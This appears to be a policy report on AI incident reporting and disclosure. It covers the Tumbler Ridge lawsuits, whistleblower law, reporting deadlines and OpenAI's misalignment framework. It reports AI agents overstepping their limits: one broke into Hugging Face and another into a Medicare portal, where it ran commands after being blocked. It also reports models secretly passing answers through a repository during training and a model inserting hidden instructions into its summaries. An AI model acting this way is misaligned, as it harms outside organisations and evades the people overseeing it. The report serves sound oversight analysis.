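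OpenAI has asked a federal court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It also argues that it had no duty to tell the police. One plaintiff had cited the duty California places on psychotherapists to protect others, and OpenAI answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

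Its lawyers added that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that daily use fell from about 30 messages to about three from November 2025. These details support the claim that staff couldn't have identified the target, but they are less useful for judging the decision in June, when staff had to assess the violent scenarios they had seen.

OpenAI also wants the cases heard in British Columbia, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear that request on 17 December. The province wants to keep the litigation in California because the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

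On 3 December, Corley refused to keep most of the chat material in the complaints secret. She allowed redactions only for instructions on making explosives or other weapons, and for one name, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She ordered the parties to file the rest publicly by 8 December and to negotiate redactions to the complete chat records. The chats should help outsiders judge how serious the warning was. They will need the internal review records, or testimony from the people involved, to find out who overruled whom.

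British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also had trouble getting information. The commissioner's office asked OpenAI for records in February, then ordered it to produce them in September. OpenAI has challenged that order in court.

### California's protection for whistleblowers

Since 1 January 2026, about six months after the dispute over Van Rootselaar's account, California's frontier AI act has protected some employees who raise concerns. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or use a contract to prevent those disclosures. The text archived by AGORA defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

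The act defines those incidents slightly more broadly here than in its reporting rules. For example, it includes theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage, as well as models below the frontier computing threshold. An engineer who watches for escaping agents should be covered. A reviewer who reads users' conversations about guns probably isn't, unless her job also involves incidents the act defines.

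A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include local police, journalists or the affected party. The RCMP is probably not a "federal authority" either, since the term in a Californian statute would normally mean an American one.

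She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Tumbler Ridge wouldn't meet the second test, because eight deaths and about two dozen injuries are below the act's threshold of more than 50, and because the danger came from a person with a gun.

The first test is more useful when an agent causes the incident. If the company fails to file a required report, a covered employee can tell the Attorney General without showing that the public is still in danger. She can also report a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework.

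If the company retaliates against an employee for her disclosure, she can sue. Once she shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can issue an order protecting her while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. However, the act doesn't set a deadline for the Attorney General to respond to her warning.

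California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, including when they report violations of the AI act. It is much less certain to protect a reviewer who gives a customer's conversations to foreign police after her employer has lawfully decided not to.

### The anonymous channel and OpenAI's policy

Large frontier developers must also have an internal process through which covered employees can anonymously raise concerns about the same kinds of danger or violation that a protected disclosure covers. The company must update the employee every month and share the concerns and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing are excluded.

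The quarterly rule lets directors learn about warnings that executives might prefer to keep to themselves, but it is too slow for most emergencies. If an employee had reported a concern about the agents' internet access on 26 May 2026 and the company had taken the full quarter to inform the directors, they might not have heard until late August, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

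OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is much broader. It applies to contractors and interns as well as employees, and covers any good-faith concern that a model or service could harm customers, third parties or society. The Compliance team manages an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, and can take a concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

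Under OpenAI's policy, the company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and provide an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. The policy sets no time targets for AI safety concerns, and their review isn't a formal investigation. A disagreement about whether to warn the police would normally be a safety concern. If a manager refused to file a report that the law required, an employee could raise this as misconduct, and the time targets would then apply. Even so, the 30-day update might come after California's 15-day reporting deadline.

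Compliance also looks mainly at whether the right people are making, or have made, a decision with enough information. If a dozen employees discussed Van Rootselaar's account and an authorised executive then decided, Compliance could conclude that the process had worked, which wouldn't help a reviewer who thought the decision was wrong.

OpenAI's 2026 policy improves on its earlier arrangements. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published that October, let staff take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomed the central role for Compliance in the 2026 version because it partly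 addressed worries about conflicts of interest in the legal team. This matters when an employee challenges a decision about notifying outsiders, because the legal team may have argued for that decision.

OpenAI now tells staff they may always report concerns to an outside authority, including law enforcement, without notifying the company first. This appears to let a reviewer call the police herself, but the same policy lists improper handling of user data as misconduct. She might also worry about the US law on stored communications, which OpenAI cited when it tried to keep the chats sealed. The policy would be more reassuring if it specified how much of a user's conversation an employee may share in an emergency.

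### Could any of these routes work within days?

The table considers a reviewer who faced the same dispute today and wanted someone to overturn the decision.

| Route | Would it cover a case like Tumbler Ridge? | Time limit for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General or federal authority, under the AI act | Probably no | None |
| Anonymous channel required by the AI act | Probably no | Monthly updates |
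| OpenAI's misconduct process | Only if someone broke a law or company policy | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days |
| OpenAI's process for AI safety concerns | Yes | None |
| Calling the police directly | Yes under OpenAI's policy, with uncertain legal protection | None |

Only a direct call from an employee could reliably get a warning to the police within a day, but that employee would bear the whole risk and would need enough confidence in her judgement to act against her company's decision. The compliance team could act quickly if it recognised the urgency, but OpenAI hasn't published a commitment to act quickly.

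Slower routes could have worked in Tumbler Ridge, because eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. A 30-day review would have finished in the summer of 2025. But the reviewers couldn't have known they had that long. More imminent attacks meet the threshold for a referral more clearly, but a monthly process is less useful against them.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that cases like this expose the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. If the law required these reports, an overruled reviewer could report the company for breaking it. The requirement would also push companies to report too much, since they would face penalties for missed threats while users bore most of the harm from mistaken referrals. Limiting the duty to cases that trained reviewers consider credible would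 reduce this problem, though a company could then pressure the reviewers.

A company could solve much of the problem itself by changing what happens when staff and executives disagree. If two trained reviewers recommended a referral, it could go ahead after 24 hours unless a named executive blocked it and gave written reasons. The reviewers could appeal a block to a second executive outside legal and public affairs, who would have another 24 hours to decide. With 200 recommendations a year, the first executive would consider about four a week.

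The same procedure, with shorter time limits, could cover break-ins by the company's own agents. An organisation under attack may need the warning within an hour, and there is usually no customer privacy to weigh against sending it. The engineer on duty could send a short technical warning immediately and leave the company's public statement to the executives.

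## Deadlines, recipients and contents of a report

The law sets how soon a company must report an incident, who receives the report and what it must contain. The table covers California, the EU and New York. The EU deadlines come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that deals with the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Incident | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
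|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Cal OES | $1 million per violation |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
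| EU: serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU: death of a person | Same | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Same | 15 days | Same | Same |
| New York: critical safety incident | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
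| New York: imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Same as above |

Illinois also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Its ordinary reports go to two bodies, the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.

In California every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can fine only large developers for failing to report. A startup with revenue of $400 million last year could train a model above the computing threshold, hide a fatal incident and face no civil penalty under the act. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so Cal OES can't punish a late report on its own.

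California's penalty is small for a large company. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would risk at most $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, for one missed report, compared with up to $300 million in the EU. The European fine is harder to impose for a missed deadline, because the code is voluntary and the AI Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay". A signatory that files on day nine instead of day five has broken its commitment, but the Commission would still have to show that it had broken the act.

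The EU gives a developer ten days to report a death but only two to report a failed power grid, perhaps because a grid failure may still be hurting people while officials wait for the report. The extra time for a death can't be for establishing the model's role, since the clock doesn't start until the developer knows about that role. Harm can also continue after a death. A chatbot that has talked one person into suicide may be having similar conversations with others, and the code has no 24-hour rule for that situation.

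### When the clock starts

A developer usually learns about an incident gradually. For example, someone outside the company announces a break-in, and an engineer suspects that one of the company's agents was responsible. Some days later, the engineer confirms this from the logs. Lawyers then decide whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident.

The EU code's deadline starts to run early in this sequence. A signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, so it can't wait for proof from the logs. The days run from when the signatory becomes "aware" of its model's involvement. A lawyer could argue that suspicion isn't awareness, but that reading would make the words about suspicion almost pointless. New York's reasonable belief standard works in much the same way.

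California's undefined word "discovers" leaves a developer more room for delay, and a proposed 48-hour deadline there would make its meaning even more important.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much a deadline can shift depending on when the count starts. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were likely involved. Counted from that day, the EU's five days ended on 25 July. If a developer could wait for a full analysis, like the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the deadline would be 31 August, 37 days later. The shortest and longest deadlines in the table are only 14 days apart. OpenAI could hardly have argued for the later date, since it announced its involvement on 21 July, but a company that kept its suspicion private might try.

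A deadline that runs from when a company first suspects an incident also gives the company a reason not to look closely. The code partly deals with this by requiring signatories to review police reports, news coverage, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. When independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, for example, OpenAI couldn't ignore the claim just because it came from outside, but it would still have to judge whether the claim was credible and the harm serious enough to report.

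The US federal breach notification rule for health records defines discovery more strictly. A hospital "discovers" a breach on the first day it knows of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. The hospital also counts as knowing whatever its staff and agents know, apart from the person who committed the breach. If California defined discovery this way, a developer couldn't delay its reporting deadline by leaving a warning with a junior team. The rule would be harsh on a company whose logs are too large for anyone to read, so regulators would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable.

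### What a first report must contain

California's reporting form requires four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Developers don't have to name the model, identify the victim or describe what they have done to contain the problem, so Cal OES could learn that an agent injured someone without learning whether the agent is still running.

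The requirement to explain why the incident qualifies can delay the report. An engineer can write the description in ten minutes, but the explanation is a legal argument, so the company will want a lawyer to approve it. If the form let a developer tick "may qualify" and explain later, staff could file on the first day.

The EU's first report is longer. To the best of its knowledge, the developer has to give:

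- the start and end dates, or its best estimate of them;
- the harm, and the victim or affected group;
- the chain of events that led to the incident;
- the model involved;
- what material is available that shows the model's part in the incident;
- what the developer has done or intends to do;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

If the developer doesn't have some of this information yet, it notes in the report what is missing. This matters with a two-day deadline, because a company may know which power station failed long before it can reconstruct the chain of events. The last item is the most useful in an emergency. For example, a developer might recommend that the authorities warn other operators of the same equipment, which doesn't require understanding how the model works.

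The developer can send the root cause analysis later, along with any related pattern from monitoring the model on the market, such as data on near misses. The analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The developer sends this information as it becomes available, in updates at least every four weeks, and then in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

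For example, if a developer files on day 5 and resolves the incident on day 90, it must send updates by days 33, 61 and 89 and a final report by day 150. The code treats an incident as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. Since the developer takes those measures itself, it has some control over when the 60-day period for the final report begins, though it must keep sending updates until then.

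In California, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, but it isn't required to do so or to send a final report. Suppose it reports one injury in a short and plain statement on day 15, then finds on day 20 that the same agent entered 40 other companies' systems. The reporting section doesn't require the developer to tell the state about those break-ins unless one of them is itself a critical safety incident.

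The code also lets a signatory combine similar incidents that happen within the reporting period into one report, provided it meets the deadline for the first incident. A signatory would therefore have had to file at most one report about the thousands of agents on the German wiki. Signatories must also keep their records of an incident for at least five years, so investigators can check the report against them.

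The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. A template saves time in the first hours because nobody has to decide what to include. It also makes omissions easier to notice, because missing information leaves an empty box.

### Who can read the report

California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, so neither a journalist nor the company that the agent attacked can obtain one with a records request. The legislature exempted them because, according to the text archived by AGORA, the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

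Cal OES or the Attorney General may share an exempt report with other parts of government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. For reports about internal use, Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The developer may still publish its own report, and the exemption doesn't prevent it from warning a victim.

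From 1 January 2027 Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so aggregation will hide less than it does for traffic accidents, where there are thousands of cases. If the companies report two incidents in a year, almost any useful detail will identify the company involved. Cal OES may then have to choose between revealing too much and publishing little more than the number of incidents.

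Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. As The Next Web points out, reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. This secrecy is one reason press reports could conflict about whether OpenAI had reported the German wiki.

Under the code, a report also isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one reason for a company's lawyers to object to an early report, but it doesn't stop the AI Office from investigating what the report describes.

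It is reasonable to keep reports confidential in the first days in exchange for faster reporting, when a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, but confidentiality is harder to justify once the flaw is fixed. Neither California nor the code sets a date for making incident reports public, so a company can keep quiet about a reported incident until someone else reveals it.

### Faster first notices in other fields

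Cybersecurity and nuclear regulators deal with the conflict between speed and accuracy by asking for very little at first.

| System | First notice | Next report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI act | 15 days | Optional | None |
| EU code of practice for AI | 2 to 15 days | At least every four weeks | 60 days after resolution |
| EU cybersecurity (NIS2) | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report |
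| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) | 72 hours | Promptly, when there is substantial new information | None, but updates continue until the incident is over |
| US nuclear emergency | 15 minutes to state and local authorities, one hour to the federal regulator | Immediately, if conditions worsen | 60 days, for most events |

NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. Article 23 requires them to send an early warning to their national cyber response team or regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. In this warning, they only have to indicate whether they suspect a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. They must send an initial assessment of the severity and impact within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and can leave the likely root cause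 for the final report.

The directive also requires the response team or regulator that receives an early warning to reply without undue delay, if possible within 24 hours, and to offer advice if the organisation asks for it. California's act requires Cal OES to review a developer's report but sets no deadline for the review. A company has a much better reason to send a rough warning if it expects help by the next day than if it expects no reply until an investigation begins.

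The American counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), gives organisations 72 hours to report a major cyber incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 72 hours start when the organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. When CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024, it expected organisations to need hours rather than days for the preliminary analysis required to form that belief.

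CIRCIA's deadlines have no legal force until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its original target of October 2025, and at the start of 2026 it was aiming for May. CIRCIA exempts reports from federal public records law and generally bars governments from using a report to take enforcement action against the organisation that filed it. California's AI act has no similar bar, so the Attorney General could use a developer's report as evidence that the developer broke its safety framework.

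Both cybersecurity laws put the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the incident, so neither would do much to make an AI developer disclose an incident it caused. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital in France, the hospital has 24 hours from when it becomes aware of the break-in to send its early warning. A developer that waits a month to tell the hospital can therefore delay the hospital's report by up to a month.

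CIRCIA probably couldn't replace California's rules either. The California statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then comply by following that law. The federal law must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk from AI models, but CIRCIA is meant to protect infrastructure from cyber incidents of every kind.

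American nuclear plants have the shortest deadlines. Each plant has emergency action levels, which are predefined conditions such as a radiation reading above a certain value. Once operators have indications that the plant has passed one of these levels, the plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes and notify state and local authorities within another 15. It must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately, and no later than an hour after the declaration.

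The operator of a US nuclear plant first calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before anyone has worked out what caused the event. The operator reports the instrument readings and the class of emergency, and must call again if conditions get worse. For most events, the operator then sends a written report with its analysis within 60 days. It can retract a notification if it later finds that the event didn't need reporting, so it has little reason to wait until it is certain.

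This speed depends on things that AI regulation doesn't have yet. Nuclear engineers have had decades to define dangerous readings, and the Commission staffs an operations centre day and night to take the calls. A one-hour deadline would achieve little if the recipient reads its messages once a day. The email about the Medicare breach sat in a public inbox until the next daily check.

AI developers could still copy the practice of sending a first notice before the analysis. Within a day, an engineer could tell the regulator which agent was involved, whose system it entered, whether it is still running and whom to call. OpenAI had access to all four facts soon after it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Explaining why the agents attacked took until late August, but the regulator didn't need that explanation to warn other platforms.

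A day is also long enough for a reviewer to discard the obvious false alarms. If half of the remaining notices were mistaken and the regulator spent an hour on each, the mistaken notices would add one hour of work for every real incident, a much smaller harm than learning about a real incident two weeks late.

### OpenAI's three tracks for misalignment

The voluntary misalignment framework that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026 sorts cases into three tracks by how much investigation they need. Investigators first establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether the incident affected anyone outside the company, according to Gulf News.

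| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

The first two targets are ambitious compared with OpenAI's earlier practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company discovered the six cases it published with the framework. OpenAI found at least three of them on 25 May, 114 days before publication. The most recent, in which an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work, was published 38 days after discovery.

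OpenAI will now publish a case even if it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. ITPro notes that the company previously often waited until it could combine several cases into one report or add them to a new model's documentation. Those delays did not come from the difficulty of the investigation, so OpenAI can remove them without making its reports less accurate.

Quick publication of minor cases could have helped before the Hugging Face attack. In one of the six cases, models exchanged answers during training by using an internal software repository as a message board, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. An OpenAI team had seen an agent use such a board by about 26 May. If someone had flagged it that day under the new framework and OpenAI had treated it as a minor investigation, the report would have been on the company's website by 11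 June, a month before the first confirmed theft from Hugging Face. OpenAI's incident response leaders might then have learned about the message board from the report.

Cases that affect people outside the company are more likely to go on the slow track, even though delay can do the most harm in those cases. That track includes notifying the people affected, and it is the only one without a timetable.

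The only time targets in OpenAI's three tracks are for publication, and a busy team tends to work towards its targets. The published timetable would be more useful if it included a deadline for telling the affected party. OpenAI may still tell an affected company long before it publishes anything. It told Hugging Face on the day it discovered the connection, and the three tracks allow it to do so again.

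### The security reason for waiting

OpenAI has a good reason to delay publishing cases that involve other organisations. If an agent got into a company through an unknown flaw, a public report could show criminals how to do the same before anyone has fixed the flaw. Even a report without technical details might reveal which product to examine. The affected company may also need time to replace passwords and find out what the agent took.

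The software industry has dealt with this problem for years through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and both wait to publish until there is a fix. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) follows this approach for flaws it finds in other people's software. A security engineer checks each finding, then OpenAI reports it privately and usually waits for the vendor or volunteer maintainers to consent before publishing it.

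In October 2026 OpenAI added a five-stage plan for fixing flaws that AI discovers, based on the experience of PHP, a programming language. Maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026). This makes sense for a flaw found by reading code, because the maintainers know who depends on their software. But if an AI agent has already broken into an organisation, that organisation should be told without waiting for the maintainers' permission.

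The 2025 policy allows for some of these situations. OpenAI may publish a flaw without the vendor's consent if there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting it, or if the vendor doesn't respond. It may also inform government cybersecurity bodies without consent. When OpenAI's own agent has used a flaw to enter somebody's server, OpenAI has direct evidence of exploitation. But the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to a strict timeline, and OpenAI reserves the right to depart from the policy.

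Security is therefore a strong reason to delay publication but a weak reason to delay a private warning to the affected company. A warning sent over a secure channel gives criminals no information. It may be wrong and waste a day of the company's time, but the company can check its own logs, which OpenAI can't do.

OpenAI would do better to notify the affected party first, within hours, and then send the regulator a short confidential notice. The public report could wait for a fix, but only until a set date, when OpenAI would either publish it anyway or explain the delay. Google's security researchers have long used a similar rule for software flaws, normally giving vendors 90 days to fix them. Without such a deadline, one slow vendor can keep the public from learning about an incident for years.

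OpenAI also still decides whether to publish. It described the first six reports as an initial set that didn't reflect the full range or severity of the cases covered, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. CNA also says that OpenAI acknowledged some earlier incidents, including RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public. An outsider who sees no new reports for a month can't tell whether the models behaved well, staff flagged nothing, or every case went to the slow track.

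OpenAI is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company also wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. A government channel could solve much of the slow track's problem if its deadline were separate from the publication process.

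### When an outside evaluator ran the test

Developers often hire other companies to test their models, and the tester may be the first to see something go wrong. Incidents with models from Meta and Google at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, raised the question of who should notify the authorities. The Indian Express reported in September that Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had disclosed incidents months after they happened, though such delays can have causes other than outside testing.

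In California, a developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its frontier models, even if the model was running on someone else's computers. An evaluator that doesn't train frontier models has no duty to report. It can report through the form for members of the public, but Cal OES doesn't have to review those reports.

This creates a gap, because the developer's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Suppose an agent under test breaks into a clinic's systems on 1 March and injures a patient by changing a prescription. The evaluator notices on 10 March, investigates for two months and tells the developer on 10 May. California's 15-day limit then lets the developer report as late as 25 May, 85 days after the break-in, without anyone missing a deadline.

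The EU code has a similar gap, since its deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. But it requires signatories to tell third parties which reporting channels exist and to make it easier for them to report incidents, either to the developer or to the authorities. Evaluators are an obvious example of such third parties, but the code doesn't require them to use these channels.

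The evaluator is usually better placed than the developer to warn the victim. It holds the test logs, and the attack comes from its network, so a victim that traces the intrusion will probably find the evaluator first. But the evaluator may have signed a confidentiality agreement that bars it from telling anyone except its client. An evaluator that depends on a few large developers for its income will be reluctant to disclose anything the agreement might prohibit.

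A contract could fix most of this by requiring the evaluator to tell the developer about any unauthorised access within 24 hours and allowing it to warn the affected party immediately. In the example, the developer would know by 11 March and its report would be due on 26 March, two months earlier than without the contract. The clinic could correct the prescription on 10 March.

Contracts can't cover every test, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and test it without the developer knowing. The developer can't report an incident it has never heard of, so the law would have to put a duty on whoever runs the test. For tests that a developer commissions, the health privacy rule offers a simpler solution. If the evaluator counted as the developer's agent, the developer's reporting period would start on 10 March, when the evaluator learned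 of the incident. Developers would then quickly insist that their evaluators tell them about incidents.

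## The Medicare portal breach, from first access to the minister's desk

On 23 November 2026, Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. Information Age used them to build a timeline that is often accurate to the minute, though it covers the government in much more detail than OpenAI.

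Researchers use the portal to get aggregated health statistics, and OpenAI's agent at first used it normally. When the portal blocked its request for certain information, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, then created a small test file and read it back.

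### How long each step took

All times in the table are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4–5am, 19 June: the agent hacks the portal | 12 August at the latest: OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | Up to 54 days |
| Escalation and decision | 12 August at the latest | 2.42am, 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
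| Delivery | 2.42am, 10 September | 2.12pm, 11 September: staff find the email | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| Triage | 2.12pm, 11 September | 5.26pm, 15 September: the Australian Signals Directorate hears of the breach | 4 days 3 hours |
| Shutting down the portal | 5.26pm, 15 September | 6pm, 15 September | 34 minutes |
| Telling the rest of the government | 15 September | 19 September: the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 4 days |
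| Telling the public | 19 September | 24 September | 5 days |

Gallagher's senior advisers heard about the breach on 17 September, 90 days after it happened, and the public heard a week later. Of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement, 83 passed before OpenAI sent its email. OpenAI hasn't disclosed when the warning reached someone who could decide to notify Australia, so escalation and decision share a row in the table.

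Some reports date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference. When it was 4am on 19 June in Canberra, it was 11am on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The email also has two dates, because OpenAI sent it at 9.42am on 9 September, San Francisco time, and it arrived in Australia in the early hours of 10 September.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI's security team found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, which the company began after the Hugging Face attack. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, saying the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

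This is a fair reason for a delay of a few days. The log of a single run can be hard to interpret, and any minister would immediately ask whether the agent had seen patients' records. But to take the portal offline, Services Australia only needed to know which server the agent had entered and how. It could then search its own logs for the rest.

Waiting also didn't give OpenAI a complete account. On 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese named three other public bodies whose websites the agent might have interacted with, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said those interactions appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. Kwon told the inquiry the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

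The security team may also have had too many cases, though Kwon isn't reported to have given this reason. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day on AI models that helped it search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. A team with that workload has to prioritise, and it might reasonably have put an old statistics portal with no patient records near the end. That could justify investigating the portal later, but the team could still have sent a two-line warning in August.

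Head Topics, which edits and republishes news stories partly with AI, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in early September, about a week before the email. If that is right, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for roughly three weeks when they met. Marles is also the defence minister and is responsible for the Signals Directorate, so few people were better placed to act on a warning.

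No public evidence shows whether Altman knew about the breach at that meeting. If he knew, he kept it from a minister whose agency could have called Services Australia the same day. If he didn't, his staff failed to brief him before sending him to meet the deputy leader of a country whose systems their agent had hacked. It seems more likely that he didn't know, because the company later handled the case like a routine security flaw. Albanese spoke to him on the weekend after the email reached ministers and complained about the delay. Altman declined to appear at the October hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so members of parliament couldn't question him about what he had known.

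### The email to a public inbox

OpenAI's notice had five paragraphs and ended "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which also cites a Guardian report that OpenAI used AI to help write it. The notice was reasonably informative. In it, OpenAI described what the model had done on the server, said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

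The main problem was that OpenAI sent its report to an inbox Services Australia had set up for the public to report security flaws. Staff who check such an inbox expect warnings about what an intruder might do. OpenAI was reporting what its own agent had already done, but it described the matter as a "security vulnerability".

OpenAI could have called the Signals Directorate's 24-hour cyber security hotline, or asked its Australian staff to ring Services Australia during office hours. The timeline records no further message from OpenAI before the Signals Directorate contacted the company on 16 September. If OpenAI had followed up by phone on the afternoon of 10 September, it would have learned that nobody had read the email. The company had already seen the value of direct contacts. In February, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it promised to establish them with Canadian police.

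### Five days at Services Australia

The agency failed to notice the intrusion for 83 days. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that it might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The portal was an old system, and Gallagher has asked for its data to move to the government's better-protected open data site. After the breach, the Department of Home Affairs ordered a government-wide stocktake of old systems within six months, as iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months* reports.

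Staff found the email in what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. An email should wait no more than about 24 hours for a daily check, so either Thursday's sweep missed it or the sweeps weren't evenly spaced. Checking the inbox every hour would fix the uneven spacing, but it wouldn't stop staff from missing an email.

The email was discovered on a Friday afternoon, and staff began "initial validation" on Monday. The agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre works around the clock, and its analysts examined the case overnight on Monday. If they had started on Friday night, the agency might have confirmed the vulnerability by Saturday.

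It could also have taken the portal offline before confirming anything. A false alarm would have done little harm, as with stopping a test run, because some researchers would have spent a weekend without statistics. One call to OpenAI's Australian office could probably have established whether the email was a hoax. On 15 September, executives weighed the effects of a shutdown, and the portal was offline that evening.

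On the same day, staff escalated the incident but rated its impact "low". That rating was defensible for the data involved, because the known losses were aggregate statistics and internal file names, but it understated how serious the event was. Security teams normally treat a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a server as one of the most serious kinds, and in this case the outsider was an AI agent that nobody had told to break in.

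The shutdown came within hours, so the rating doesn't seem to have slowed the technical response. It had more effect on who heard about the breach. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, planned to tell Gallagher's office at a "regular catchup" two days later. After her advisers heard about the breach, the minister asked for an "urgent formal meeting".

The written brief that Gallagher's office circulated on 18 September again described the incident as low impact, with no regulatory implications. Its list of things for which there was no evidence closely followed the one in OpenAI's email, including the mention of credentials. Agency staff were still going through their logs that day to check whether the agent had done anything OpenAI hadn't mentioned. A later iTnews headline reported that the agent had accessed "credentials" through the portal, which would contradict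 both the email and the brief.

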